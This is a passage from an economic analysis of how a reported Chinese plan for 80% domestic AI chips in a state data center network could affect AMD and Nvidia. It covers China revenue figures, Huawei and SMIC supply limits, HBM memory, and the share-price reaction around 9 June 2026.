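AMD has not forecast MI308 sales since. According to MarketBeat's AI-generated summary of the February call (2026), managers were assuming no Chinese sales beyond the $100 million. The later guidance is consistent with that, but AMD could also have included small sales without listing them. Nvidia, by contrast, explicitly assumed zero each time.

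AMD also obtained some US licences for the MI325, a stronger accelerator, in February 2026. The chip is subject to the same US inspection and 25% tariff as Nvidia's H200. In its report for the June quarter, AMD (2026) said it did not yet know whether China would allow any MI325 imports. It also listed Chinese import rules, customer demand and US licences among the conditions for further MI308 sales.

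When Bloomberg reported the draft plan, AMD had US permission to sell two accelerators to certain Chinese customers, but its disclosed sales had already shrunk to an immaterial amount. A 20% limit on foreign AI chips in the state network could therefore reduce AMD's existing accelerator business only slightly.

### AMD's total revenue from China

AMD's annual accounts show a much larger Chinese business, according to the extract in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting*.

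| Year | China and Hong Kong | All countries | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.4 billion | $22.7 billion | 15% |
| 2024 | $6.2 billion | $25.8 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $7.8 billion | $34.6 billion | 22% |

These figures are based on customers' billing addresses, so they include processors that factories in China buy for laptops they export. AMD's 22% is therefore not directly comparable with Nvidia's 9%, which is based on where customers are headquartered.

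The table doesn't break down Chinese revenue by product. Data center products made up 48% of AMD's worldwide revenue in 2025. If their share was the same in China, they brought in about $3.7 billion there, most of it presumably from EPYC, AMD's line of server processors. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the world's PC production is in China and AMD's largest announced accelerator customers are American. But even half that amount would be almost five times the disclosed MI308 sales.

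EPYC also faces fewer political obstacles than the MI308. AMD names certain Instinct accelerators and certain Versal programmable chips, but not EPYC, in its discussion of the 2023 export controls as products it can't ship to China without a licence. Unlike AMD's accelerators, EPYC probably still had substantial sales in China in June 2026, which a Chinese purchasing rule could reduce.

### How the plan could affect server processors

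A server processor, or CPU, runs a server's basic software, prepares data and sends work to the accelerators. An AI data center needs CPUs even if all its accelerators come from Huawei. Su told analysts in May that AI systems used to have one CPU for every four or eight accelerators, but the ratio was moving closer to one to one. This is because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on CPUs. She expected the world market for server CPUs to exceed $120 billion by 2030, twice AMD's forecast from the previous November.

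If Su is right, the state network will need more CPUs than older AI data centers did. Those CPUs don't have to come from AMD, because Huawei and other Chinese companies also design server processors.

The Chinese government was limiting foreign processors in state purchasing before the draft plan. Under guidelines the Financial Times reported in March 2024, government agencies above the township level were to require "safe and reliable" processors when buying computers and servers. The first official list had 18 approved processors, all from Chinese companies. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the largest telecom carriers to phase out foreign processors at the core of their networks by 2027.

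The instruction to the carriers matters most here because China Mobile and China Telecom would be the main operators of the new network. It is unclear whether the instruction covers only the equipment that runs their phone and internet services or also the data centers where they rent computing power to customers. If it covers both, AMD will lose this business by 2027 even if the government never adopts the draft plan.

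If the instruction does not cover the data centers, AMD's position depends on how officials define core technology. Suppose that each year the operators spend $29.5 billion on AI chips, the middle case used earlier, and an illustrative $3 billion on server processors.

| What the 80% applies to | Most that operators could spend on foreign server processors per year |
|---|---|
| AI chips only | $3.0 billion |
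| AI chips and server processors added together | $3.0 billion, if all the AI chips are Chinese |
| Each type of chip separately | $0.6 billion |

A broad definition might not hurt AMD. If officials count all chips together, Chinese accelerators alone would bring the network above 80%, and operators could buy all their server processors abroad. AMD would lose most if processors had their own 80% minimum, because it would share only $0.6 billion a year in sales with Intel. Shanghai's 2024 plan set separate targets for computing chips and storage, so such a rule is possible.

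Private companies could keep buying EPYC in any of these cases, unless officials extended the requirement to them. Tencent was among the cloud companies that announced new or expanded services on EPYC processors in early 2026, according to AMD (2026).

AMD could also redirect its EPYC processors more easily than its MI308s, which it had designed for China. EPYC is a standard product with customers around the world, and Su said in May that the supply chain was tight. If Chinese state operators turn down processors while supply is tight, AMD could sell them to other customers, probably without another large charge.

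### Chinese sales compared with AMD's growth

AMD's revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.377 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Data center revenue nearly doubled to $8.546 billion, 64% of the total (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). The company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3% (凤凰网, 2026, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*).

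| Chinese business, per quarter | Share of Q3 revenue | Share of Q3 data center revenue | Share of Q4 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI308 sales forecast for early 2026: $100 million | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Highest disclosed MI308 sales: $390 million | 2.9% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| All foreign AI chip sales the plan would allow, middle case: $1.5 billion | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| All AMD revenue billed to China, 2025 average: $1.9 billion | 14% | not comparable | 11% |

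AMD's guidance has a margin of 3%, or $510 million, either way, which is more than the highest disclosed MI308 sales. AMD could therefore lose all sales of the chip in China and still end the quarter within its forecast range.

The plan's 20% allowance for foreign suppliers could matter more to AMD than to Nvidia. At $5.9 billion a year, it would equal 1.4% of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue but about 11% of AMD's 2026 revenue, which should be roughly $52 billion. A quarter of the allowance would add almost 3% to AMD's revenue. But at early-2025 market shares, AMD and the other foreign suppliers besides Nvidia would together get only about $0.3 billion a year. AMD would do better only if Chinese officials kept Nvidia's chips out of the network and let AMD's in, and nothing in the reported terms suggests that they will.

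AMD's recent growth came from data centers, where revenue rose by about $4.2 billion from a year earlier. The company's total revenue rose slightly less, by $4.1 billion, because combined PC and gaming revenue fell. AMD attributed the data center growth to demand for its EPYC processors and the launch of its MI450 accelerators. Server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

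Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, links the demand for server processors to AI agents. He also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta are using Helios, AMD's complete rack of accelerators and processors. All five companies are American, and the draft plan does not affect their orders.

The fourth-quarter forecast implies that revenue will rise by another $3.6 billion, more than nine times the highest disclosed MI308 sales. AMD expects this growth to come from Helios and its newest EPYC processors. Some of the EPYC growth may come from Chinese cloud companies, but accounts of the third-quarter results don't break down server sales by country.

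### What AMD has said

Neither Su nor AMD is known to have commented publicly on the draft plan. On 4 August, AMD published its first results since the Bloomberg report, and the release covers neither the plan nor current sales to China. On that day's call, managers reminded investors that the year-earlier quarter included the $800 million MI308 charge, according to Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

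In its report for that quarter, AMD warned investors that the United States, China or other countries might promote domestic products or try to depend less on foreign ones, and that such policies "may materially impact our business". The warning could apply to the plan, but it isn't a response to it, because it doesn't mention the data center network and companies routinely include broad warnings of this kind.

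AMD was more specific about Decrees 834 and 835, which China's State Council issued in 2026. They give Chinese authorities more power to investigate and restrict foreign companies that carry out other countries' export controls. AMD warned that obeying US law could expose it to Chinese countermeasures. These could affect any of its business in China, including sales to private companies and PC makers, which the draft plan would not restrict.

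AMD does not appear to have mentioned China when it presented its third-quarter results on 3 November. 凤凰网 reports the new guidance without a figure for China, and Kovar describes Su's remarks on customers, supply and the PC market but none on Chinese sales or the plan. Press accounts leave out parts of a call, so China may still have come up. Silence would not show whether AMD's managers expect the plan to hurt the company.

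## Whether Chinese chipmakers can supply 80% of the network

The draft plan would take sales from Nvidia and AMD only if Chinese companies can fill the orders. If they can't, officials could build the network more slowly, accept weaker chips or waive the 80% requirement for some sites. Only a waiver would bring Nvidia and AMD any business from the network.

In the middle case used earlier, operators would spend $29.5 billion a year on AI chips, of which Chinese chipmakers would have to supply 80%, or $23.6 billion. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei makes 50% to 60% of China's AI chips, so if its rivals charge similar prices, the whole industry will earn $20 billion to $24 billion this year, and the network could use its entire output.

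Other buyers have already claimed much of this supply. Huawei based its forecast on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. If state operators get their chips first, these companies will receive fewer and will want more from Nvidia. A shortage of Chinese chips could therefore help Nvidia sell more to private customers, even if state operators never buy from it, as long as the NDRC approves the imports.

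### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

Chinese buyers received about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, according to IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them, Huawei 812,000 and AMD 160,000. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

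Other firms' estimates differ widely. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports estimates from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives the investment bank Bernstein's estimates of Nvidia's market share, and *The Great Decoupling* (Park) gives Bernstein's figure for Huawei.

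| Estimate | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei | All Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 (cards shipped) | 55% | 4% | 20% | 41% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 (cards shipped) | 34% | no figure reported | 28% | at least 47% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | 40% | no figure reported | no figure reported | no figure reported |
| Bernstein, 2026 forecast | 8% | no figure reported | about 50% | no figure reported |
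| TrendForce, 2025 (AI servers) | 34% for all foreign suppliers | included with Nvidia | no figure reported | 66% |
| TrendForce, 2026 forecast (AI servers) | 21% for all foreign suppliers | included with Nvidia | no figure reported | 79% |

IDC's count for early 2026 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show almost no licensed AI chip sales to China in those months. IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include restricted chips such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The 678,000 cards could be smuggled chips, older stock held by distributors or graphics cards that need no licence. Bernstein's 8% is closer to what Nvidia could sell openly.

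TrendForce's forecast suggests that Chinese chipmakers' share of China's whole AI chip market will almost reach 80% this year. But market share doesn't measure whether buyers got enough chips. When a government keeps Nvidia out, the Chinese share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips.

### The designers

After Huawei, the largest Chinese suppliers in 2025 were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, which shipped 265,000 cards, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, which shipped about 116,000 each. Moore Threads and Biren are much smaller. Neither is listed separately in the 2025 table that Tom's Hardware published, where the unnamed suppliers shipped a combined 133,000 cards.

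DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast in April that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei supplying over half. The research firm expected low factory yields, unstable memory supply and Nvidia's hold on software to limit these companies to about 13% of the world market.

China has plenty of chip designs. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in early 2026. But most of them depend on the same few factories for processors and memory, so making more chips for Cambricon can leave less capacity for Huawei.

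### Manufacturing without the most advanced machines

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. US and allied export controls keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses older machines and prints each of the finest layers in several passes. This is slower and costs more, and each pass can introduce errors.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. The group expects TSMC to keep roughly this two-to-one advantage through 2030.

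A designer can make up for larger transistors with a larger piece of silicon, but the share that works then falls quickly. In the simplest model,

share of working pieces = e^(−defects per square centimeter × area in square centimeters).

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that defect rate, 18% of pieces of silicon the size of those in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C (about 665 square millimeters), would work. At the size used in its successor, the Ascend 950 (about 400 square millimeters), 35% would work. This is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller, even though larger ones would have made the new chip somewhat faster.

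SMIC may still have enough capacity for Huawei. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 143 pieces the size of the Ascend 950's, and 50 of them would work at the rate above. Each chip needs two working pieces, so 1.5 million chips would take about 60,000 wafers a year. That is 5,000 a month, or 8% of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026.

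Tom's Hardware, however, argued in June that the network could grow only as fast as SMIC could make chips, because the lines for its most advanced stable process were already running above 93% of capacity and every approved Chinese designer was competing for them. Both accounts can be right. SMIC also makes phone processors on these lines, so it could still have room for AI chips if officials tell it to put them first. It could reassign wafers much sooner than China could produce enough memory.

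### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI based this estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
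| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. It is also plausible given IDC's count of 572,000 for the first half, though Huawei would have to ship over 60% more in the second half. The smuggling estimates are the weakest part. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

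Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 16%, use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About a third use foreign HBM from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. The remaining half use slower memory.

Future supply depends mainly on CXMT. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. If Huawei gets most of this and has no other HBM, its 2028 output would match the computing speed of just under a million Nvidia H100 chips. Its 2026 output, using memory from all sources, is equivalent to 880,000. Huawei might need until 2028, the year officials want the network connected, to replace the foreign memory it is using up now. It could produce more computing power by continuing to make chips without HBM as well.

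Even this forecast may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a much more optimistic account, in which CXMT is already shipping memory equivalent to what the Korean company SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. That would put China one product generation behind.

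Rising prices suggest that supply was tight. In September, Huawei quoted more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts.

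Higher prices for Chinese chips could make the 80% requirement easier to meet if officials measure it by spending. An operator whose Chinese chips become 50% more expensive could reach 80% with a third fewer of them, but the network would have less computing power.

### Huawei's chips and the H200

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor but different memory. The PR version went into mass production in early 2026, and Huawei planned to release the DT version in the fourth quarter. The table compares Epoch AI's figures for both versions with those for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that the US has licensed for export to China.

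| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,979 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The 950DT has half the H200's computing speed and 83% of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes the cards shipping in 2026 will have only 96 GB of memory, because HBM is scarce.

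Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request. The model can process all the words of the request together, so it does many calculations for each number it fetches from memory. Writing the answer depends much more on memory bandwidth, so the 950DT is better suited to it. This division lets Huawei save its HBM for the stage that needs it most.

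Two Huawei 950DT cards together match the computing speed of one Nvidia H200. At the September price, the pair costs about $74,500, while an H200 costs about $27,000 before the US tariff. Buyers pay the higher price because they can't freely import the H200.

Huawei's first planned chip that beats Nvidia's H200 is the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. By then Nvidia will be several generations past the H200, but US rules keep those newer chips out of China. The gap between the Huawei and Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers are permitted to buy is therefore much smaller than the gap between the two companies' best chips.

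### Joining more chips together

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. A developer can divide a model among many processors, each of which does part of the calculation and passes its results to the others. On paper, 2,000 Ascend 950DTs match 1,000 H200s. If the Huawei chips lose a fifth of their time waiting for data from each other, matching the H200s takes 2,500.

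Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, which has the same computing speed as an H200. By that measure, the system does the work of about 230 H200s. It draws roughly 560 kilowatts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 29 servers, with 232 chips, would need about 300 kilowatts, excluding the network between them. Huawei's system needs nearly twice as much power for similar work.

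China can afford this better than most countries. Its electricity generating capacity has grown rapidly over the past 15 years, while that of the US has stayed relatively flat, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. The energy subsidies described earlier also shift part of the bill to the government, and carriers building a national network can put data centers where power is cheap.

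Communication between chips gets harder as systems grow. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, which is too many for such a network, so it places 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, but messages between groups share links that can become congested. The larger system also has more optical parts that can fail.

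This design suits many recent language models, which consist of specialized parts called experts and use only a few of them for each word. An operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so that each chip stores and calculates less. Most messages between the chips are tiny, so the speed of a single link matters less. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge the SuperPoD.

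Large systems also use up scarce chips quickly. If Huawei put all 320,000 of the 950DTs expected in 2026 into full-size SuperPoDs, it could build 39.

### Moving software from CUDA

Most developers write their models in a programming framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for each kind of calculation. CUDA supplies these routines on Nvidia chips, and CANN supplies them on Huawei chips. A common model that uses only standard routines may need few changes to run on Huawei chips. If a model's developers wrote their own CUDA routines to make it faster, someone has to rewrite them. Engineers then check that the new version gives the same results, since small numerical differences can add up over a long training run. They also adjust how it uses the chip's memory and its links to other chips.

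Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 words or word fragments per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. A Huawei chip with half an H200's speed could easily produce much less than half as much output if its software is poor.

Training models is the hardest task for Chinese chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on earlier Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Older Ascends also required a programming style that didn't work with code written for Nvidia GPUs, so Huawei added support for Nvidia's style to the 950. It has also made much of its CANN software open source and connected it to PyTorch and other common tools. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times'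 *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

Switching to domestic chips should cost the state network less than it would cost Alibaba or ByteDance. China Mobile and China Telecom rarely bought Nvidia chips, so they have little CUDA code of their own to convert. Their customers may have more, and would have to adapt their programs to the network or stay with a private cloud that still has Nvidia chips.

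### What Chinese companies plan to buy

Bloomberg Intelligence ran the July 2026 survey of 60 Chinese executives mentioned earlier. The executives expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30% at the time of the survey, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026). Many were evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon. Infrastructure spending was over budget at 80% of the companies, mostly because of the cost of AI projects.

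The headline on Gao's article overstates these results. The executives still planned to spend 54% of their accelerator budgets on foreign products, at a time when Chinese officials were discouraging such purchases. These are only plans, and the sample has the limits noted earlier. But the survey suggests that many ordinary businesses, if free to choose, would keep their share of domestic chips well below 80%.

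### The forecast of 76% by 2030

Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will meet about 76% of the country's demand for AI GPUs by 2030, up from 33% in 2024. According to the Vietnamese site index.vn, the bank estimates the market at about $67 billion in 2030 because it expects Chinese cloud companies to invest $130 billion that year and spend 51% of it on AI GPUs and related infrastructure.

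The network could still meet its 80% target with a national share of 76%, because officials can direct Chinese chips to the network first. At that share, Chinese suppliers would sell about $51 billion of the $67 billion in chips bought in 2030. The table shows what would be left for other buyers if the network spent $29.5 billion of the $67 billion.

| Chinese share of the network's chips | Chinese chips left for other buyers | Chinese share of other buyers' chips |
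|---|---|---|
| 80% | $27.3 billion | 73% |
| 100% | $21.4 billion | 57% |

In both cases foreign companies would sell about $16 billion of chips in China. A stricter rule for the network would only move those sales to private buyers. This assumes that both governments allow the sales, which they mostly did not in late 2026, and that Morgan Stanley's market forecast includes the state network's purchases. The bank also warns of risks to its forecast, since China still depends on foreign equipment to make memory and other chips, and Chinese GPU companies will have to become profitable to keep growing after 2028.

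China might also need fewer chips than planned. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC co-chief executive Zhao Haijun warned that the rush to build could leave data centers idle, and compared it to building highways before there is traffic. SMIC profits when customers order more chips, so Zhao had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Data centers can sit idle even during a chip shortage if local governments build them where there are few customers, or equip them with hardware that developers don't want. Slower construction would make the 80% share easier to meet without helping Nvidia or AMD.

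### Whether a shortage would bring back US chips

McGuire argues that China will need American chips. He estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power that year and 2% in 2027, even if it made far more chips than most analysts expected. He expected the shortage to get worse as Chinese demand kept growing. He concluded that China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips.

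Events have supported only part of this argument. McGuire's most generous scenario for 2025 assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, double the highest public estimates he knew of, and IDC later counted 812,000. But Epoch AI still estimates that Huawei's computing output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving so fast. His explanation of the H20 refusal has held up less well. The US did offer a better chip, the H200, and the Chinese government let in only small numbers. The roughly 600,000 H200s left in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the combined computing speed of all the chips Huawei will make this year. The Chinese government was willing to leave those H200s unused during a shortage, so it will not easily give up its 80% requirement.

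TrendForce argues the opposite in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). It expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 and says suppliers are maturing in manufacturing, packaging and cooling. Guaranteed orders should help them further. A memory maker that knows it can sell its output for five years can borrow to build a factory, and chip designers would gain the revenue and customer feedback that Huang worried about giving Huawei. Nvidia improved CUDA with the same kind of feedback from demanding customers.

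Guaranteed orders help least with the immediate problem, though, because Huawei can already sell more than it makes, and more demand will not get it the foreign lithography machines or memory that export controls block. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, in an optimistic scenario where China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output and should be ample for a state network.

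The shortage is likely to be worst in 2027, when the stockpiled memory is gone and CXMT is still expanding. Officials could respond by approving more H200 imports for private developers than they did in the summer of 2026, while keeping the state network for domestic suppliers. Nvidia would then gain some sales, mostly to former customers. AMD would first need import approval for its MI325X.

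## How share prices and analysts' forecasts responded

On 9 June 2026, the day Bloomberg reported the draft plan, Nvidia's shares closed down 0.2% at $208.19, according to Fund Library's *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). AMD's shares fell 3.0% to $475.51, according to StatMuse (2026). The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the US, fell 1.9%. No outlet or analyst is known to have attributed either company's fall to the plan.

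### 9 June and the days after

The table shows how Nvidia and AMD shares moved over five trading days. The last column shows a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund's prices come from Fund Library's *State Street SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust* (2026).

| Date | Nvidia | AMD | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | −0.2% | −3.0% | −0.3% |
| 10 June | −3.7% | −4.9% | −1.6% |
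| 11 June | +2.2% | +8.0% | +1.7% |
| 12 June | +0.2% | +4.7% | +0.5% |
| 15 June | +3.5% | +7.0% | +1.8% |

By 15 June Nvidia was 1.8% above its price on the eve of the Bloomberg report, and AMD was almost 12% above.

Chip shares were already volatile before news of the plan came out on 9 June. On 5 June the semiconductor index fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020, after the chip company Broadcom reported disappointing results. Nvidia lost 6% that day and AMD 11%, according to Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). Both falls were much larger than those on 9 June.

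Chip stocks also swung widely during the day on 9 June, which the closing prices don't show. The semiconductor index rose almost 2% in the morning, was down nearly 8% around midday and then recovered most of the loss. Nvidia fell as low as $199.34, according to StatMuse, 4.5% below its previous close. AMD's low was almost 11% below its previous close. A Reuters story in Business Recorder, written during trading, reported Nvidia, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron down between 3.5% and 7%. Comparing the news with midday prices would therefore suggest a much stronger reaction than comparing it with closing prices.

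The timing doesn't fit a reaction to the plan very well either. The Next Web had relayed Bloomberg's story before US trading opened, so investors who thought the plan would hurt Nvidia could have sold at the open, but chip shares rose at first.

Market reporters offered other explanations. Tsilis (2026), in *Closing Bell*, blamed profit-taking after a long rally and OpenAI's confidential filing to sell shares to the public, which could leave investors with many more AI shares to absorb. Business Recorder pointed to nervousness ahead of inflation figures and the stock market debut of SpaceX. AP's *More swings for AI stocks drag Wall Street back* (2026) described doubts about whether AI shares had risen too far. According to Briefing.com's *Tech retreat drives losses, broader market holds firm* (2026), the reversal "came without a news catalyst". Reporters often have to guess why prices moved,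 so these accounts can't rule out a small effect of the plan.

### The abnormal return

A simple calculation can separate a company's own news from a general rise or fall in the market. It compares the share's actual return with the return its usual relation to the market would predict:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's. The number b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a b of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. The number a is the share's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move.

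A straight line fitted to Nvidia's daily returns against the S&P 500 fund's over the 19 trading days from 12 May to 8 June has an intercept (a) of about −0.23% and a slope (b) of about 2.6. On 9 June, Nvidia fell 0.22%, from $208.64 to $208.19, and the S&P 500 fund fell 0.29%, from $739.22 to $737.05.

- Predicted return: −0.23% + 2.6 × (−0.29%) = −0.98%
- Abnormal return: −0.22% − (−0.98%) = +0.76%

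Nvidia's shares therefore did slightly better than expected given the market's fall. If the plan hurt the share price that day, other influences more than offset it.

The gap of 0.76 percentage points is well within ordinary noise. In the 19 days used for the estimate, Nvidia's return typically differed from the prediction by about 2 points. With errors of that size, a gap of 0.76 points or more would occur on roughly seven days in ten without any special news. A one-day effect would have to exceed about 4 points to stand out clearly.

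Nvidia's abnormal returns from 9 to 15 June add up to about −2.4 percentage points, but the typical error over five days is about 4.6 points, so this longer period doesn't show whether the plan affected the share price. It also includes other news, such as the inflation figures published on 10 June.

AMD's abnormal return on 9 June, estimated from the previous 15 trading days, was about −2.8 percentage points, which was smaller than its typical daily error of 3.3 points. The estimate also depends on the assumption that AMD would keep rising by about 1% a day beyond what the market explained, as it had in late May. Without that assumption, the abnormal return is −1.7 points.

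The estimates have other weaknesses. One extreme day, 5 June, strongly affects Nvidia's b, although excluding that day raises the abnormal return only to about 1 point. Nvidia is also one of the largest companies in the S&P 500, so a fall in its shares lowers the market return it is compared with, which hides a little of any effect.

#### How large an effect to expect

The test would probably have missed the plan's effect even if investors had taken the news badly, because even an extreme estimate of the loss is smaller than the test's error on a normal day. The earlier upper estimate of the loss to all foreign chipmakers was $13.3 billion a year, or $66.5 billion over five years. If the whole loss had fallen on Nvidia, which was worth about $5.05 trillion on 8 June, it would have come to 1.3% of the company's value. The true effect on its value would be smaller, because the estimate measures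 revenue rather than profit.

A share price also responds only to news that changes what investors expect. If their forecasts already assumed no AI chip sales to Chinese state data centers, a rule against such sales would leave those forecasts unchanged, but it could still remove the chance of future sales. If investors had seen a one in ten chance that the carriers would someday buy $5 billion of Nvidia chips a year, losing that chance would lower expected revenue by $500 million a year, about 0.1% of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027.

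The small move on 9 June could mean that investors thought the plan was harmless, or that they thought it was harmful but already reflected in share prices. It does not support the claim that the plan caused a sharp fall.

### What analysts said about the plan

Analysts wrote mostly about who would gain. According to AASTOCKS's *Citi* (2026), the investment bank Citi expected the plan to benefit SMIC and Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker, along with chip packagers and suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Citi thought smaller designers of AI chips would do especially well because state-backed data centers are more willing to buy from many suppliers. UBS also named SMIC and Hua Hong as beneficiaries in a headline on the same page.

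In a second note, which AASTOCKS also summarizes, Citi listed the server makers IEIT, Lenovo and ZTE, the data center operators GDS and VNET, and the state-owned carriers.

Citi considered the 80% requirement achievable because Chinese chipmakers had already captured "the vast majority" of the country's accelerator market in 2026, while imports of Nvidia's H200 had largely stalled. On this view, the plan would formalize a shift that had mostly happened already. Citi may have overstated the shift, given IDC's later count of Nvidia's shipments.

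Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that making the network a national strategy "ensures policy alignment and capital mobilisation", according to The Next Web. His comment is about whether the network will get built, and readers can infer little from it about foreign suppliers.

Trivium China dismissed the 2 trillion yuan as "peanuts" beside the $760 billion that the largest US cloud companies were due to invest in 2026, and argued that China would have to spend much more to spread AI through its economy. It also said the sum was already known. If that is right, the 80% requirement was the only part of the plan likely to surprise investors in Nvidia and AMD.

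#### Share prices of the expected winners

Beside the Citi notes, AASTOCKS shows SMIC up 7.0% and Hua Hong up 10.1%. These quotes are from 15 June, six days after the Bloomberg report, and Nvidia and AMD also rose strongly that day. A plan that moved orders from American to Chinese companies should have pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so general enthusiasm for chip shares is a more likely cause than the plan. Quotes from 12 June, beside the second note, show Lenovo up 1.6% and ZTE, which was also expected to benefit, down 1.0%.

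Neither page gives share prices for Cambricon, Hygon, China Mobile or China Telecom. The plan's likely effect on the two carriers' shares isn't obvious, since it would bring them business but also a great deal of construction to manage and pay for.

### Whether forecasts still included China

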